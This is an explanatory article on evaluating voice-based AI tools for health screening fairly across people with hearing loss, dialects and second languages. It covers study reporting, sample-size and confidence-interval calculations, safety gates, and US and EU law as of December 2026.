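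Gautam and colleagues asked people a single yes-or-no question about whether they believed they were experiencing cognitive decline. The answer reflects worry and self-awareness as well as cognition. Some chatbot questions also asked about similar changes, such as losing track of conversations, so the models could succeed by recognising a complaint the person had already made. The best model based on the interviews explained only about 6% of the variation in scores on a timed letter-comparison task, the study's objective cognitive measure.

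GRACE had a more relevant reference standard, because clinicians assessed the same people. Its agreement with the clinicians varied greatly by topic. It found 97% of the cases in which people took many medicines, but only 57% of psychological problems and 56% of difficulties with daily functioning. Its overall sensitivity of 72% is therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect depression or trouble with dressing.

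### What should a study report?

The amount of evidence a tool needs depends on what it is for. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (2025) recommends prospective studies matched to the agent's use and level of risk, with randomised trials for high-risk uses such as recommending treatment. A falls questionnaire that a nurse checks with the patient needs less evidence than a dementia screen that decides who gets an appointment.

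For any of these uses, researchers should report how many people they invited, how many started and how many finished. They should give these numbers separately for people with and without each barrier, which means measuring hearing and sight and recording schooling, first language and dialect. If they exclude people who cannot hear the test voice, they need to report how many, because a health service would still have to assess those people.

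"Could not be assessed" should be a third possible result, alongside "flagged" and "cleared". The next table shows an invented study with 400 people in each group.

| | No hearing loss | Hearing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Started the assessment | 400 | 400 |
| Could not be assessed | 12 (3%) | 72 (18%) |
| Unimpaired people flagged, of those assessed | 35 of 350 (10%) | 58 of 290 (20%) |
| Impaired people flagged, of those assessed | 32 of 38 (84%) | 32 of 38 (84%) |
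| Impaired people flagged, of all who started | 32 of 40 (80%) | 32 of 60 (53%) |

If the researchers pooled the groups and left out unfinished assessments, they could report a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 85%. Those figures would be correct, but they would not show the doubled false positive rate or the many impaired people with hearing loss who received no result.

To fill in the last row, researchers have to give the reference examination to everyone who starts the voice assessment, including those who could not finish it. The examination must also be fair. For people with hearing loss, it could include written questions. For second-language speakers, it could be given in their first language or use a test designed for many cultures, such as the RUDAS. The examiner should not know the tool's result.

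A service that phones people at home should test the tool over ordinary phone lines, with background noise and no researcher in the room, and should record when a relative helps. It should repeat at least part of the test after a major change to the speech recogniser, synthetic voice or language model. Breithaupt and colleagues adjusted their agent during the study in response to what they observed. This is sensible in a pilot, but it means that the results do not describe one fixed system.

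### How many people are enough?

Suppose a tool wrongly flags 15 of 50 healthy people who speak a regional dialect. The observed false positive rate is 30%, but another 50 people would probably give a somewhat different figure. A simple 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.30 and n = 50, this gives a range of about 17% to 43%. The Wilson method, which Gautam and colleagues used, is more reliable for small samples and gives 19% to 44%. In either case, the true rate could be tolerable for some purposes or bad enough to make the tool useless.

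A result with no errors can also mislead. If the true false positive rate were 6%, the chance of seeing no false positives among 50 healthy people would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. A perfect result in a group that size is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of healthy people tested gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

| Healthy people tested in the group | Plausible range if 30% are flagged | Highest plausible rate if nobody is flagged |
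|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19% to 44% | 6% |
| 200 | 24% to 37% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 27% to 33% | 0.3% |

A study needs more people to detect a smaller difference between groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 10% and 30%, a study needs about 60 healthy people in each group. To detect a difference between 10% and 15%, it needs about 680. The Sheffield research could detect a gap between multilingual and English-only speakers because the gap was large, 33% compared with 13%.

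Sensitivity is harder to measure because only impaired people count towards it. If a tool detects 40 of 50 impaired people with hearing loss, its true sensitivity could be from 67% to 89%. If one in ten people with hearing loss in the community is impaired, researchers would have to examine about 500 of them to find 50 who are impaired. Recruiting from memory clinics is quicker, but clinic patients often have more obvious symptoms, so the tool may look better than it would in general screening.

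By this measure, the evidence for the one-minute voice classifier is very limited. Its sensitivity of 88% comes from detecting seven of eight people, which is compatible with a true figure from 53% to 98%. Its specificity of 100% comes from 12 people and is compatible with a true figure as low as 76%. One person with MCI scored 0.493, just below the cut-off of 0.5, so a slightly different recording could have changed the result.

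The best model in the chatbot study was right about 23 of 31 people, or 74%, with an uncertainty range of 57% to 86%. A program that answered "no decline" for everyone would have been right about 20 of them, or 65%. The 74% was the highest of 18 results on the same 31 people, and the lowest was 48%. Picking the best of many results tends to favour a lucky one. Gautam and colleagues point this out and do not treat the figure as a firm ranking. Choosing one model in advance and testing it on new people should give a fairer estimate.

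Counting answers instead of people can make a small study look more precise than it is. The confidence interval for GRACE's overall sensitivity runs from 67% to 76%. An interval this narrow would normally require about 390 impaired people, so the calculation must pool many findings from the 70 participants. One person with a weak voice may cause several errors, so findings from the same person are not independent and the real uncertainty is greater.

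### How to compare speech recognition fairly

In their guidance on comparing speech recognition between groups, Herron and colleagues recommend calculating an error rate for each speaker and then averaging across speakers. For example, a group might include one clear speaker who provides 90 recordings with a 5% error rate and nine others who each provide 10 recordings with a 30% error rate. The average across recordings is 17.5%, but the average across speakers is 27.5%, which is closer to what a typical member of the group would experience.

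Their formula for the number of speakers needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here, σ is the typical variation between speakers and δ is the smallest difference the study should detect. If σ is 15 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference in word error rate takes about 141 speakers per group, four times the 35 needed for a 10-point difference.

When researchers compare groups, they should also match people on other characteristics. Herron and colleagues did this with spoken commands from 593 people. At first, men appeared to have about twice the error rate of women, and people aged 31 to 45 appeared to do worse than every other age group. When the researchers compared only people who matched on the other recorded characteristics, such as ethnicity and first language, they found no broad effect of sex or age, but Black speakers still had higher error rates than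 others. The data include no speakers in late old age, so the finding about age cannot be extended to an 85-year-old.

Suppose recordings of people with hearing loss contain more background noise because they turn up the television. Comparing them with equally noisy recordings of other people shows whether the recogniser handles their voices fairly, but it leaves out the effect of the extra noise in their homes. A health service needs both the matched comparison, to help find the cause of any errors, and the unmatched one, to measure the harm.

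Herron and colleagues suggest that researchers consider removing speakers with extreme error rates, because one unusual person can distort the average of a small group. Some speakers in their example had average error rates above 100%. This recommendation suits research on speech recognisers better than health assessment, where these speakers are the people the system fails completely. A health assessment study can report the average without them, but it should also report how many there were and count them as "could not be assessed".

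A screening tool could be unfair even if its word error rates were equal across groups, because the recogniser could get more of the important words wrong in one group.

### Should a good average make up for a dangerous failure?

*Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes a framework that follows a conversation from beginning to end. It covers whether the system recognises important words, keeps their meaning, gives advice that fits local care, spots danger and passes the case to a person who can act. It also covers whether the patient can hear, understand and follow the response, and who is responsible for the system.

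Before testing, clinicians would decide which failures are critical. The framework then applies what Hussein calls "non-compensatory safety gates", meaning that good results elsewhere cannot offset one of these failures. In a hypothetical example, a system that phones Somali-speaking patients after surgery could be blocked from use because it missed a warning sign in one call, even though it performed well on average.

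A tool can also be required to meet a minimum standard for each group of users. It might detect urgent problems in 99% of callers overall but only 80% of those with a strong dialect. If dialect speakers are 5% of callers, they barely affect the average, but testing them against a separate standard would reveal the problem. A service could then improve the recogniser, or offer those callers a human assessment while using the tool for others.

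Hussein describes the framework as an untested concept and sets no universal numerical thresholds. Whether a tool passes would depend heavily on the number of test cases. If a tool misses 1% of warning signs and a single miss blocks it, it has a 61% chance of passing a test with 50 warning signs but only a 5% chance with 300. A company could therefore improve its chances by testing fewer cases. Regulators or buyers could prevent this by setting the number of cases for each group and the acceptable failure rate in advance.

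To show with 95% confidence that a voice screening tool misses fewer than 1% of warning signs, researchers would need to test it on about 300 warning signs without a miss. Repeating the test for each of four dialects would take about 1,200 warning signs. Real emergencies are rare in routine calls, so researchers would probably have to use actors or recorded speech for much of this testing, then monitor the tool in real use.

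### What does the law require in December 2026?

The main US and EU laws on discrimination, accessibility and AI don't set a maximum false positive rate for people who have hearing loss or speak a dialect. A tool can therefore comply with these laws without good evidence that it works for these users.

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal funding. A 2024 rule applies this ban to tools that support clinical decisions, including AI. Since May 2025, organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A voice recording can reveal several of these traits but does not explicitly measure any of them, so it is debatable whether the duty to find such tools covers every speech classifier.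 The general ban on discrimination still applies.

US protection against indirect racial discrimination weakened in 2026. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule under which the US health department (HHS) no longer uses disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means unequal effects from a policy that treats everyone the same on paper. A classifier that ignores ethnicity but flags healthy Somali speakers much more often than other healthy speakers could have such an effect. The change does not repeal the Section 1557 rule on clinical tools, but it could make cases based only on unequal error rates harder to pursue.

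A 2024 rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act requires organisations that receive HHS funding to make their websites and mobile apps, including apps supplied by an outside company, meet version 2.1 AA of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the deadline by a year, to May 11, 2027 for organisations with 15 or more employees and May 10, 2028 for smaller ones. According to Reed Smith's *OCR extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Section 504*, even providers whose only federal money is Medicare Part B payments must comply, and HHS plans to review the requirements further.

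The rest of Section 504 still applies during the delay. HHS states that organisations must make reasonable modifications for people with disabilities, within limits such as undue burden. A clinic whose automated phone assessment is unusable for a deaf patient may therefore already have to offer another way to take it. This duty matters because the web guidelines do not apply to ordinary phone calls. The guidelines also don't cover whether a recogniser understands weak or accented speech, so an app could meet the standard and still record the wrong answers.

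Health software certification provides little reassurance on these points. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the US agency responsible for certifying health IT has cut 14 criteria and revised seven. A clinic should check what a current certificate covers and ask for separate evidence about any voice tool connected to its records system.

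The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 28, 2025. It covers specific consumer products and services, including smartphones, computers, telephone services and online shopping, but not healthcare in general. A new tablet may have to be accessible even if the health assessment on it falls outside the Act. A company that sells assessments to consumers online may have to make the purchase process accessible. Older EU rules cover the websites and apps of public bodies, including public hospitals.

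Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required developers of conversational systems to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must meet any applicable accessibility requirements, so a quick spoken announcement may not be enough for someone with hearing loss.

The AI Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems will cover AI medical devices that need outside certification, which could include software that screens for dementia. Developers will have to examine their data for bias and meet accessibility requirements. These duties were originally due in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. As of December 2026, they do not yet apply to these devices. EU medical device law already requires clinical evidence for software that counts as a medical device.
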